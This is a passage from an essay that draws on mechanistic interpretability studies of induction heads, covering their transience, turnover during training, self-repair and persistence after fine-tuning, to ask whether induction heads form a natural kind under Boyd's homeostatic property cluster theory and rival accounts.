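Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found a case of this. They reused the image task from Chan and colleagues with only bursty sequences, so a network could always either copy the right label from the context or memorise it. They trained for up to 50 million steps, whereas Chan and colleagues had stopped after 500,000.

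In-context learning appeared, peaked and then declined, while the training loss kept falling and memorisation slowly improved. The decline also occurred when the researchers replaced the images with token vectors from the LLaMA language models. Making the networks deeper had no consistent effect on the decline, but other changes did affect it.

| Change | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
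| More classes of character | Higher peak, slower decline |
| Many more images of each character | Lower peak, faster decline |
| Longer vector at each position | Higher peak, slower decline |
| Moderately Zipfian class frequencies | Much later peak, slow decline |
| Extremely skewed class frequencies | Never appeared |
| A moderate penalty on large weights | No decline in the period tested |

The penalty, called L2 regularization, seems to favour copying because a copying circuit needs smaller weights than a memorised list of 1,600 classes. It seems to have preserved copying by limiting memorisation, not by strengthening the attention heads. When Singh and colleagues applied the penalty only to the attention layers, in-context learning still faded. It faded less when they applied the penalty to the MLPs or to the part of the network that encodes the images. When the penalty was too strong,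 the fading returned.

These experiments measured what the networks could do, so they don't show what happened to the circuit. They used two seeds per setting and did not include a language model.

### A successor that reuses the induction head

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines a smaller network with two attention-only layers. Each input contained two labelled characters and a third for the network to label, drawn from 12,800 classes. In-context learning again appeared and faded. Unlike plain memorisation, the strategy that replaced it works only if the correct label is somewhere in the context, but it doesn't matter which character that label is next to.

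Suppose character X always had label 24 in training and character Y always had label 25. A test sequence swaps the labels and then gives X as the query.

| | In-context learning | Successor strategy |
|---|---|---|
| What first-layer heads attend to from a label | The character before it | The label itself |
| What second-layer heads do | Attend to the label next to X and copy it | Attend to the label that X had in training and copy it |
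| Answer for X in the swapped sequence | 25 | 24 |

To find out which layer caused the change, the researchers took snapshots throughout the run and replaced each one's second layer and output weights with those of the finished network. After an initial flat stretch, these hybrids behaved much like the originals, with in-context learning rising and then fading. When they instead held the first layer as it was at some point in the run, behaviour hardly changed after that point.

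So only part of the circuit survives. The second-layer heads that had served as induction heads go on copying labels, but the first-layer heads stop recording the preceding character. Singh and colleagues think that these heads come to translate each label into a typical image of its character, though they could not verify this directly. The copying and the dependence on an earlier layer persist, but the previous-token attention and the contribution to in-context learning are lost, so properties that had formed together separated within a single run.

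The successor strategy also helps form the circuit that it later displaces. When the training data could be fit only by copying, the network learned very slowly. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had finished learning the successor strategy.

They also trained a network on data that only the successor strategy could solve, then switched it to the standard data, on which copying works too. In-context learning appeared for a while if they switched early, but never appeared if they switched after the successor had fully formed. So the standard data do not produce the circuit from every starting point.

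### Why nothing held the circuit in place

A small mathematical model in the same paper suggests the reason. In simplified notation, the loss is

L = (E<sub>1</sub> + μ) × E<sub>2</sub> + α |a|² |d|²

where E<sub>1</sub> is the error of copying and E<sub>2</sub> the error of the successor. The vectors a and d are the first-layer parts that the two strategies need, and the last term penalises having both. The constant μ represents a small disadvantage of copying that no amount of training removes.

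If μ is above zero, perfect copying still leaves a loss of μE<sub>2</sub>, and training can reduce it by developing d. As d grows, the last term pushes a towards zero. If μ is zero, perfect copying removes the whole loss, and the strategy that forms first stays.

The first term of the formula is a restoring force that pushes a towards its ideal value with a strength proportional to E<sub>2</sub>. While the successor is poor, weakening the copying circuit raises the loss considerably, and training repairs the circuit. As the successor improves, the same damage raises the loss less and less, and the force disappears.

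Copying was at a disadvantage in the experiment, probably because the character in the context and the one to be labelled were different drawings, so the match was imprecise. When Singh and colleagues used the same drawing in both places, in-context learning persisted. With the same change, it also showed no sign of declining in 12-layer networks like those in the 2023 study.

Ordinary text is closer to this version of the task, because the second "Mira" in a document is the same token as the first. Text also keeps introducing unfamiliar names, so Musat and colleagues' formula implies that memorisation never completely removes the gradient for an induction head. Language models trained on ordinary text should therefore keep some restoring force. This is an inference from small networks, but it would explain why induction heads are so easy to find in fully trained language models.

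### Heads that change while the computation stays

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence from larger models. It tracks the circuits for four simple tasks as Pythia models train on 300 billion tokens. In one task, the prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the correct continuation is "Mary".

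The circuit for this task has three steps. First, induction heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, and in most of the models, heads that detect duplicate tokens contribute to this step. Their output goes to a second group of heads, which steers a third group, the name-mover heads, away from "John". The name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it.

Individual heads did not keep their roles, but performance on the tasks did not fall. In the 160-million-parameter model, one name-mover head acquired its function after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost it at about 30 billion. The main successor head, which raises the probability of "Friday" after "Thursday", lost its function late in training, just as a head in another layer gained it.

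Tigges and colleagues tested whether the computation had changed by measuring how much of the effect at each step of the computation passed through the expected type of head. They took these measurements at many points in training, in models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed steady, generally above 50 per cent and above 70 per cent for the final step. The remainder could still have changed, but a switch to a different method would probably have altered the shares.

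Tigges and colleagues describe in detail the replacement of heads other than induction heads, but *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* found a similar turnover among induction heads. The turnover is consistent with a restoring force that acts on the function rather than on any particular head. Under this explanation, when one head weakens, the loss rises, and gradient descent strengthens whichever heads can most easily take over. But a second head could instead grow first and make the original redundant, so that nothing corrects the original's drift. Tigges and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Disabling a head partway through training and then continuing training on the same text would help distinguish the two explanations.

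The data experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which delayed induction heads later caught up, come close to such a test. They suggest that induction circuits receive consistent gradients because they lower the loss across so much of the text. If so, gradients continue to push the model towards the circuit well after it usually forms. However, the experiments delayed the heads' formation rather than damaging a finished circuit.

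### Compensation for a removed head

Trained networks also compensate for damage without further training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer during a test of factual recall, another attention layer increased its effect on the output.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on a wide range of text. They measured each head's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token, and then replaced that output with the head's output on unrelated text. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. This compensation occurred for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was rarely complete, and it varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the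 original effect.

Some of it comes from simple arithmetic. Before computing the final scores, a transformer divides its residual stream by a number S that reflects the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so S falls to S′ and every remaining contribution grows. The change in the correct token's score is

(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

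If the original score is 10, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51, or −0.31, so rescaling alone makes up 0.19 of the 0.5 lost. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30 per cent of the compensation. Neurons in later layers also compensate, because some of them normally cancel part of what earlier components write and cancel less of it when a head is missing.

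When a head is removed, other components preserve only part of the output, the weights stay the same, and the head does not recover, so this compensation is not homeostasis of the circuit. During training, it would even weaken a restoring force, because damage to the head would raise the loss less and so produce a smaller gradient to repair it. That may be one reason heads can lose their roles while performance holds steady.

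Training also cannot have selected the compensation as a defence against missing heads, since a model never loses heads in normal use, as *The Hydra Effect* points out.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After initial training, developers usually train a language model further on narrower data. This data leaves out much of the text that the circuit helped predict, so the later training shows what happens to the circuit when the force restoring it weakens.

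In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of four models on each of six datasets, which covered sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They counted induction heads with the usual test on repeated random tokens. GPT-2 small had 24 to 26 after fine-tuning on each dataset, and Llama-3.2-1B had 57 to 64. The largest model, Llama-2-7B, had 49 to 61 after fine-tuning on five of the datasets but only 15 after SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Part of that drop may come from the counting rule, whose cut-off depends on how the scores of all the heads are distributed.

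The researchers also identified the heads that mattered most for each task and measured their overlap with the induction heads, dividing the number of heads in both groups by the number in either. For GPT-2 small, the overlap was 16.66 per cent on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, and 1.96 per cent on SST-2, a set of film reviews to classify. The model had 24 induction heads in both cases, but the overlaps and group sizes imply that 19 of the 24 were among the most important heads for the questions and only 2 were for the reviews.

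If the task had kept the heads in place, more of them should have survived where the task used them. The equal counts suggest that the heads lasted because nothing removed them. Training was short, at most three passes through the data, and Li and colleagues used no weight decay, so nothing steadily shrank the weights of heads the task did not need. Which heads qualify, or how strongly they work, could still have changed while the counts stayed equal. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that useful heads may move to later layers during fine-tuning. In its fine-tuned models, induction was strongest in the top third of the layers on tasks that involve forward copying.

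*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models trained from the start without a reward for in-context copying. They did not show the usual abrupt onset, and their prefix-matching scores were lower, but some prefix matching remained. A model may still develop previous-token heads for other purposes, and later heads can pick up their output. When the researchers fed such output into an untrained network, its highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Ordinary trained models score nearly 0.9 or more, so only a weak tendency towards the attention pattern remains without a reward for copying.

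In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training a model further. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce given answers. They studied the circuit that one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, uses to answer science questions. Of the 297 attention heads in this circuit before the new training, 68 per cent were still in it after reinforcement learning, against 52 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. There is not yet evidence on how reinforcement learning affects induction heads.

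Much of this overlap could arise by chance, because the circuit includes about half of the model's heads. Random selections the same size as the two later circuits would include 51 and 46 per cent of the original circuit's heads. By that standard, supervised fine-tuning preserved little of the original selection. The retained share also rose from 69.8 to 72.5 per cent during one reinforcement-learning run. Rojas Nunez and colleagues take this as a sign that training can restore disrupted parts, but the rise is about eight heads, and the results of automatic circuit searches can vary by more than that on an unchanged network.

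*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports what looks like the opposite pattern. Heads that support reasoning appeared and disappeared during reinforcement learning, while heads that emerged in supervised fine-tuning were more static. This study tracked heads that emerged during the new training, so the two studies followed different heads. Neither study shows whether reinforcement learning maintains an induction circuit.

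### Whether a kind needs maintenance in each member

This evidence is a serious problem for one reading of Boyd's theory. Magnus, in *NK≠HPC*, quotes an early version by the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, in which the properties of a kind occur together in one thing and reinforce each other there, even when the environment changes. The parts of an induction circuit may do this during training, because each strengthens the gradient for the others. They no longer do this in a finished model, so a circuit would stop meeting the condition when training ended.

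Magnus argues that philosophers have commonly understood the theory differently from Boyd. Boyd's definition is looser because it does not require the mechanism to operate inside each member.

His treatment of species supports the looser reading. The causes he lists, such as gene exchange, act on a population over generations, and none of them prevents a particular sparrow from losing its black bib. A stuffed sparrow in a museum has no living processes, but an ornithologist can still measure its bill to learn about other sparrows. In *Reply to Boyd on Historical Kinds and the Special Sciences* (2014), Ruth Millikan, another philosopher of natural kinds, places the homeostasis of a sexually reproducing species in its gene pool, where it comes from a very stringent requirement on any new gene that enters.

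A species, then, maintains its cluster of traits largely by producing new members that have it. For induction heads, the corresponding process is training new networks. The comparison is imperfect, because sparrows inherit their traits from other sparrows, while a network trained from random weights inherits nothing from earlier networks. There is no pool of circuits in which selection could correct errors. The cluster recurs only if the conditions that produce it recur, and those depend largely on what engineers choose to build.

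Production is also the more relevant requirement for projecting from one network to another. Such projection needs what Slater calls cliquish stability, meaning that a new head with some of the properties will probably have the rest. But researchers mostly study finished models, so the circuit has to form early in training and last until the end. The image experiments show that it can disappear before then. The Pythia results suggest that on ordinary text the computation usually lasts, though not always in the same heads.

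Extending a finding from a model to its fine-tuned version relies instead on the circuit staying in place after the original training no longer rewards it. Inertia may keep it there if the fine-tuning is brief and uses no weight decay. After longer training on data with little to copy, especially with weight decay, a researcher would have good reason to test the heads again.

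## Whether several causes together can ground one kind

Each of the four candidate causes leaves something unexplained. Repetitive text and a loss that rewards prediction favour any circuit that copies, and induction heads may never form even in an architecture that permits them. Gradient descent favours the key-shifting circuit in simplified models, but it acts only through the other three causes. A defender of Boyd can accept all this and argue that the four causes together are the homeostatic mechanism.

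### Several mechanisms for one kind

Boyd's theory allows several causes together to ground one kind. His definition refers to mechanisms in the plural, and his 1999 essay lists several for species. Most of these have some counterpart in the training of networks.

| Cause that Boyd lists for species | Nearest counterpart for induction heads | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Common selection pressures | The training text together with the loss | Close: both determine which changes pay off |
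| Limits on how a body can develop | The architecture | Close: both rule out some forms in advance |
| Sets of genes that work well only together | Circuit parts that strengthen one another under gradient descent | Fairly close |
| Gene exchange within a population, and isolation from others | None between separate runs | Networks trained from random weights exchange nothing |
| Organisms' effects on their own niche | Text written by models in later training data | Weak: GPT-2 developed induction heads before such text was common |

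The data and the objective share a row because neither exerts any pressure without the other.

Wilson, Barker and Brigandt (2007) argue in *When Traditional Essentialism Fails* that one kind can have many mechanisms. In their view, common ancestry, interbreeding, a shared niche and shared developmental constraints help to hold a species' traits together, and their relative importance may vary from species to species. These causes depend on one another. Interbreeding spreads genes through a population, and the genes affect which animals mate and whether their offspring are fertile. *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* (2011) takes a similar view of mental disorders, tracing each to a network of mutually reinforcing mechanisms at several levels.

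Another reason to prefer the combination is that many philosophers read Boyd's "mechanism" strictly, as an organised set of parts whose activities produce something the parts could not produce alone (Onishi and Serpico, 2021, *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*). Neither the amount of repetition in a text nor an architecture is a mechanism in this sense, because each is a state and not an activity.

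In *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, De Canson (2026) uses this distinction to answer the objection that many kinds have no mechanism. Iron deficiency is a state, and people with slightly low iron often have no symptoms. Iron deficiency anaemia is a disease because the lack of iron reduces haemoglobin, so less oxygen reaches the tissues, causing breathlessness and fatigue. De Canson therefore counts the anaemia as a kind with a mechanism, and the deficiency as something that can take part in one. Repetition in text is like the deficiency, in that it becomes part of a mechanism when gradient descent acts on it through a loss and a network.

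A combination of causes can ground a kind only if the same combination recurs dependably. Joint sufficiency is not enough, because every event has some set of conditions that together produce it, including a run of a hundred reds at roulette.

Species have an advantage because their causes can partly replace one another. Asexual organisms do not interbreed, yet common ancestry and a shared niche can still keep their traits together. The causes of induction heads mostly lack this redundancy. Two-layer transformers did not develop the heads on text with too little repetition, and ordinary one-layer transformers did not develop them even on suitable text. If four conditions were all necessary and each held independently in 95 per cent of new networks, all four would hold in only 81 per cent. Because laboratories copy one another's designs, the real conditions are not independent and occur together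 more often than this.

Wilson and colleagues also discuss members that lack some of the typical properties. They imagine a kind with ten such properties, a to j. One member has a, c, e and g, while another has b, d, f and h. Both can belong to the kind although they share none of these properties, and a third thing with four of the ten might not belong. To settle such cases, researchers have to find out how much of the causal structure remains when a property is missing, not just count properties.

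This test separates two unusual cases among induction heads. Olsson and colleagues found a head that matches text across languages. It has a low copying score, but it still matches earlier context and promotes related output. The one-layer models with mixed keys copied without any previous-token head, so they lacked one of the three parts whose interaction helps explain why the circuit forms abruptly. Each case lacks one property of the cluster, but the one-layer models lack more of the causal structure, so they are the more marginal case.

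A group can also be a kind even when studies disagree widely about its members' internal details. Wilson and colleagues report that three studies listed the genes most active in stem cells, and the lists had only one gene in common. Some biologists have proposed that "stem cell" names a function that a cell can have to some degree, in some surroundings, and can lose. This description fits well with attention heads that gain and lose roles during training. Wilson and colleagues still treat stem cells as a kind, because the ability to self-renew and produce other cell types usually occurs together with several other properties.

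### Craver's objections

If mechanisms define kinds, researchers should split a category when they discover that it has two mechanisms, and merge two categories when they discover that both have the same mechanism. Craver (2009) objects in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that mechanisms cannot settle such questions impartially, because human conventions help determine which mechanism defines the kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and the next begins.

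The boundaries between the causes in training are largely a matter of convention. One can count weight decay as part of the loss or the optimizer, and the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) as part of the data or the design. These choices do not affect which heads form, so they do not undermine the kind.

The question of where the circuit ends is harder to dismiss. In the model that *The Communication Map of a Transformer* examined most closely, the heads that passed the behavioural test did only part of the copying. Researchers who study only those heads are studying a different object from those who include the larger group connected with them, and findings about one may not hold for the other.

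De Canson replies to the same problem about disease by pointing out that philosophers already have several theories of what makes a part belong to a mechanism, but does not choose between them. On Craver's theory, a part belongs if changing it changes what the whole does and activating the whole changes what the part does. An induction head meets both conditions, since removing it can reduce copying and repeated text brings out its characteristic attention pattern. A previous-token head clearly meets the first, but it attends to the preceding token whether or not the text repeats. Existing theories therefore make the question more precise, but they do not always give the expected answer.

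How much detail a description includes affects the kind more directly. A broad description of induction covers both transformers and Mamba, but one that requires attention heads excludes Mamba. De Canson discusses a similar choice about multiple sclerosis, in which immune cells destroy the insulation around nerve fibres. In the relapsing-remitting form, the body repairs some of the damage and symptoms partly recede. De Canson says this repair never happens in the primary-progressive form. Doctors regard the two forms sometimes as one disease and sometimes as two, depending on whether the difference matters for their purpose, and de Canson sees no reason to insist that only one practice is right.

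This does not make every grouping acceptable. No single mechanism underlies all cases of multiple sclerosis and heart disease and nothing else, so nobody can make them one disease by deciding to. The same limit applies to attention heads. A researcher may reasonably study induction in general or only the key-shifting circuit, but a category containing induction heads and the heads that continue "Thursday" with "Friday" would have no mechanism of its own. De Canson's reply works best when the categories are nested, like a disease and its subtypes. Induction heads can be divided by how they find the earlier passage or by what they copy, and heads that are grouped together under one division may be separated under the other. Researchers would then have to choose a division as well as a level.

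Craver's remaining difficulty is that causal histories and mechanisms do not always correspond one to one. People who catch HIV in different ways develop the same condition, while late-stage syphilis can take quite different forms. Similarly, next-token prediction and masked diffusion both produce induction, and in the image experiments one run produced a copying circuit and then another circuit that replaced it.

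De Canson's way of classifying diseases offers a solution. Smoking may cause lung cancer in one person and heart disease in another, so it cannot define either disease. Lung cancer is defined by the uncontrolled division of lung cells, the process that underlies its symptoms throughout. By analogy, an induction head would be defined by the working circuit in the trained network, however the network acquired it.

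The homeostatic mechanism would then be the circuit itself. The four candidate causes are all in the network's history, so they would explain why there are so many induction heads but would not define the kind.

The analogy works only in part. Within the circuit, the record left by the previous-token head explains why the induction head attends where it does. But matching and copying depend on separate sets of weights within the induction head, so a finished head's matching doesn't make it copy. The two go together because copying the attended token lowered the loss during training and each strengthened the gradient for the other. Explaining induction heads therefore requires their training history as well as their present workings, whereas de Canson can explain a disease's symptoms from the underlying process alone.

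### Token-level and concept-level induction heads

The question of when to split a kind arises in practice in language models, because some induction heads copy whole words. Suppose the word "waxwing" consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". When the word recurs, an ordinary induction head at the second "w" attends to "ax" and promotes it. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads that attend to "wing", the end of the word, where models tend to store the meaning of the whole. They call these concept induction heads.

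They looked for heads that carry more than the next token. In each prompt, a sequence of random tokens occurred twice, followed each time by the start of a word, and only the first occurrence included the whole word. They ran this prompt and a corrupted version whose first half contained unrelated tokens. Then they took one head's output from just before the second "w" in the intact run and inserted it at the same place in the corrupted run. The head's concept score is the average increase in the probability of the word's second token:

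concept score = average of P(second token, with the head's output inserted) − P(second token, without it)

The head acts one step before "w", so "ax" is two tokens ahead. A head that raises the probability of "ax" probably carries information about the whole word. For the token score, the researchers replaced the words with random tokens and measured the probability of the next one. As a control, they tested whether heads also raised the probability of random tokens two steps ahead. The largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real words.

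The two scores were uncorrelated across heads, and few heads ranked near the top on both. The researchers then removed heads of each type while models copied or translated lists of ten words. The table shows the pattern in Llama-2-7b.

| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Little effect | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |
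| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Much worse | Little effect |

Either route can copy English words, so the model could do without one of them. Two of the other three models behaved similarly, but removing token heads had less clear effects in Pythia-6.9b. With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop in an equivalent form.

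Concept heads also work across languages. Feucht and colleagues took the heads' output from a prompt for translating a Spanish word into Italian and inserted it into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. Llama-2-7b often responded with the Chinese translation of the Spanish word.

This is a strong case for splitting under the rule that different mechanisms make different kinds. The heads attend to different places and carry different information, and a model can lose one type while keeping much of the ability that depends on the other. Someone who knows only that a head scores high on prefix matching should expect it to help with random tokens but not with translation.

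There are also reasons to group the two types together. Some heads do both jobs. The head with the third-highest token score in Llama-2-7b also attends to the ends of words, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether a token or a concept. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the strongest concept heads had high token scores earlier in training, so one type may develop from the other, although the pattern was less clear in Pythia. Both types also form in a single run, from the same text, loss, architecture and optimizer.

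The shared history does not outweigh the differences in what the heads do, because the same training produces many components that nobody would call induction heads. It seems best to treat concept heads and token heads as subkinds of a broader kind, with most useful generalisations applying to the subkinds. The researchers tested what the heads attend to and promote, which does not settle whether concept heads depend on previous-token heads as token heads do. If they do, the broader kind would support more inferences than it does now.

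### Accounts that drop the homeostatic mechanism

Two other accounts of natural kinds do not require us to identify which mechanism holds the cluster together. Slater requires only that the properties be cliquishly stable, so that finding some of them makes the rest probable. One reason is that some of the best examples of kinds have no such mechanism. Every up quark has the same charge and spin, perhaps simply as a matter of fundamental law. Slater concludes that being a natural kind is a status a category can have in a given line of inquiry, provided its properties stay together under the changes that matter there.

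On this account, induction heads in ordinary transformers have a fair claim to be a kind, and nobody would have to determine which of the four causes is responsible. Heads that match earlier text reappear across new random seeds, and the previous-token heads that feed them also reappear in the few seeds where researchers have checked. The claim is weaker across model sizes, because less is known about composition in large models, and it fails for research that compares attention with other architectures.

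Onishi and Serpico argue that this account leaves some good inferences unexplained. Biologists found interlocking gears on the hind legs of a young planthopper, which keep the legs synchronised when it jumps. They could reasonably expect other young planthoppers to have the same gears, because such a complex feature must have some developmental or evolutionary cause that the insects share. Knowing that other properties cluster together gives no reason, on its own, to expect a newly discovered property to belong to the cluster.

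The head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that matches rhyming words is a similar discovery. Someone who knows only the usual cluster has no particular reason to expect such a head in other models, but would have at least some reason to look for one if they also knew that training text contains rhymed verse and that predicting line breaks lowers the loss.

Their other criticism is that when a cluster changes with circumstances, a stable-cluster account can list the properties found together in each condition but does not explain how the lists are related. Gold, for example, is solid at one temperature and liquid at another, and chemists can explain how the two sets of properties are related. Induction circuits also change with circumstances. In masked diffusion models, the query comes from an earlier head because all masks look alike. Two separate lists of properties would leave out that explanation.

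Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, still bases kinds on causes but does not require homeostasis. On his account, a kind has a few core properties that cause many others. Gold's core properties are its atomic number, 79, and one of a small range of atomic masses. In the right conditions, these cause its density, melting point and colour. By contrast, very little follows from something being dirt, since sand, oil and soot can all be dirt.

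Khalidi also treats projectibility as a relation between two properties. Knowing that a stone is an emerald justifies expecting it to be green but not expecting it to be oval. Induction heads fit this account well. A high prefix-matching score supports the inference that a head will attend to the right place in a new repeated sequence but not, in models above a billion parameters, that the head matters much for few-shot accuracy.

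On Khalidi's account, the core of an induction head would be the capacity to match a record of earlier context and copy what it finds. When text repeats, this core would produce the attention pattern and the contribution to predicting later tokens. This account is the most favourable to treating induction heads as a kind, because it does not matter that several causes produced the core or that nothing maintains it afterwards. The early onset would no longer help to define the kind, because it precedes the finished circuit and so is not one of its effects.

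But the account does not avoid Craver's problems. Onishi and Serpico consider a property Q<sub>1</sub> that produces P when it occurs with Q<sub>2</sub> or Q<sub>3</sub>. One can draw this as one node, "Q<sub>1</sub> with Q<sub>2</sub> or Q<sub>3</sub>", or as two nodes, "Q<sub>1</sub> with Q<sub>2</sub>" and "Q<sub>1</sub> with Q<sub>3</sub>". If kinds are nodes with many effects, the first drawing gives one kind and the second gives two, although both describe the same facts.

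The two constructions of the induction circuit have exactly this form. Let Q<sub>1</sub> be a head that matches and copies, Q<sub>2</sub> an earlier head that records the preceding token, and Q<sub>3</sub> an earlier head that fetches the position of the previous occurrence. Q<sub>1</sub> can predict a repeated sequence with either Q<sub>2</sub> or Q<sub>3</sub>. One node can represent both circuits if the aim is to predict the model's output, but someone who plans to disable the earlier head needs two, because removing Q<sub>2</sub> would break only the circuit that uses it.

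Onishi and Serpico also examine a proposal by the philosopher Benjamin Jantzen, who groups systems by the changes that make no difference to how they work. For a token-level induction head, one such change is renaming tokens consistently. If "Mira Voss met Mira" becomes "Kato Lund met Kato", the ideal prediction is renamed in the same way, from "Voss" to "Lund". Both constructions pass this test, so they belong together under Jantzen's proposal. Concept heads fail it because arbitrary renaming turns words into nonsense.

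But there are many possible changes to test. People react differently to so many substances that, with enough tests, every person would become a separate kind. Attention heads present the same difficulty. If a token has occurred twice with different successors, replacing the first successor changes the output of a head that follows the earliest one but not of a head that follows the latest. This test would therefore separate the two heads. Researchers have to decide which changes matter, so the classification again depends on their interests.

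Onishi and Serpico conclude that any satisfactory account of kinds will involve human interests, but they do not think this makes kinds unreal. People choose what a classification is for, but which classification serves that purpose depends on facts about the world. This seems right for induction heads. Researchers can choose whether to study literal copying or copying of meaning, but removing the two types of head has separate effects whichever they choose.

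### Laboratories that copy one another

The same circuits may keep appearing simply because laboratories use similar transformer designs, train them with similar optimizers and collect text from many of the same websites. If the networks are all variations on one recipe, their similarity is less impressive than the number of networks suggests.

A standard formula from statistics shows how serious this could be. If n observations all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of

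n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent observations. With 40 models and a correlation of 0.5, the result is about 2. Adding more models of the same sort would never raise it above 2. Nobody knows the right value of ρ for induction heads, but surveys that count models from a few families clearly contain less independent evidence than their totals imply.

Experiments are less vulnerable to this problem. When Aoyama and colleagues changed the repetition in artificial text, or Olsson and colleagues changed the keys, they compared networks that differed in one chosen respect, so a shared recipe cannot explain why the heads disappeared below a certain level of repetition. The effect might still be different under a recipe that no laboratory has tried.

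Shared history is also not a direct rival to the four causes, because laboratories usually copy each other's designs, training text and training methods, and these affect circuits only through the four causes. Copying therefore explains why those causes so often occur together. The exceptions are models that inherit something from another model, such as fine-tuned versions that start from its weights or models trained to imitate it. Agreement between such a model and its source is no evidence that circuits arise independently.

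This history might help to define the kind. In one clause of his definition, Boyd individuates the property cluster much like a historical object. Its typical properties and the mechanisms behind them can change over time while the kind remains the same, as when a species evolves. Wilson and colleagues note that the theory allows kinds to be historical but doesn't require it. Descent from a founding population is one of the typical properties of a species. But ecologists generalise about predators, and molecular biologists about transfer RNA (molecules that bring amino acids into place when a cell builds a protein), without treating either as a single lineage.

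Suppose that engineers with no knowledge of existing transformers invented the same design and trained it on ordinary text. If the four causes work as the experiments suggest, the resulting networks would develop induction heads. Who designed the networks would be an odd reason to deny that these were induction heads. But a bird that evolved separately on another planet would not be a house sparrow, however closely it resembled one. "Induction head" is therefore more like "predator", which applies regardless of ancestry, than like "house sparrow". Common descent explains why there are so many induction heads of one type, but it does not help to decide which heads count as induction heads.

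Boyd's clause still helps researchers follow the kind as designs change. In hybrid models, recurrent layers now help find information in the prompt, and the typical circuit may gradually come to include them. Researchers could keep treating the circuits as one kind as long as each stage grew out of the last and findings carried over between neighbouring stages.

Laboratories copy one another's recipes, which has a mixed effect on projection. While a recipe remains popular, the conditions for induction heads occur together in most new networks, and researchers can expect the usual circuit. But a successful change to the recipe can also spread quickly. For example, Godey and Artzi's added copying component left their largest models with far fewer induction heads. If most laboratories adopted something similar, findings about how ordinary models divide copying among their heads could stop applying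 to most new models at about the same time.
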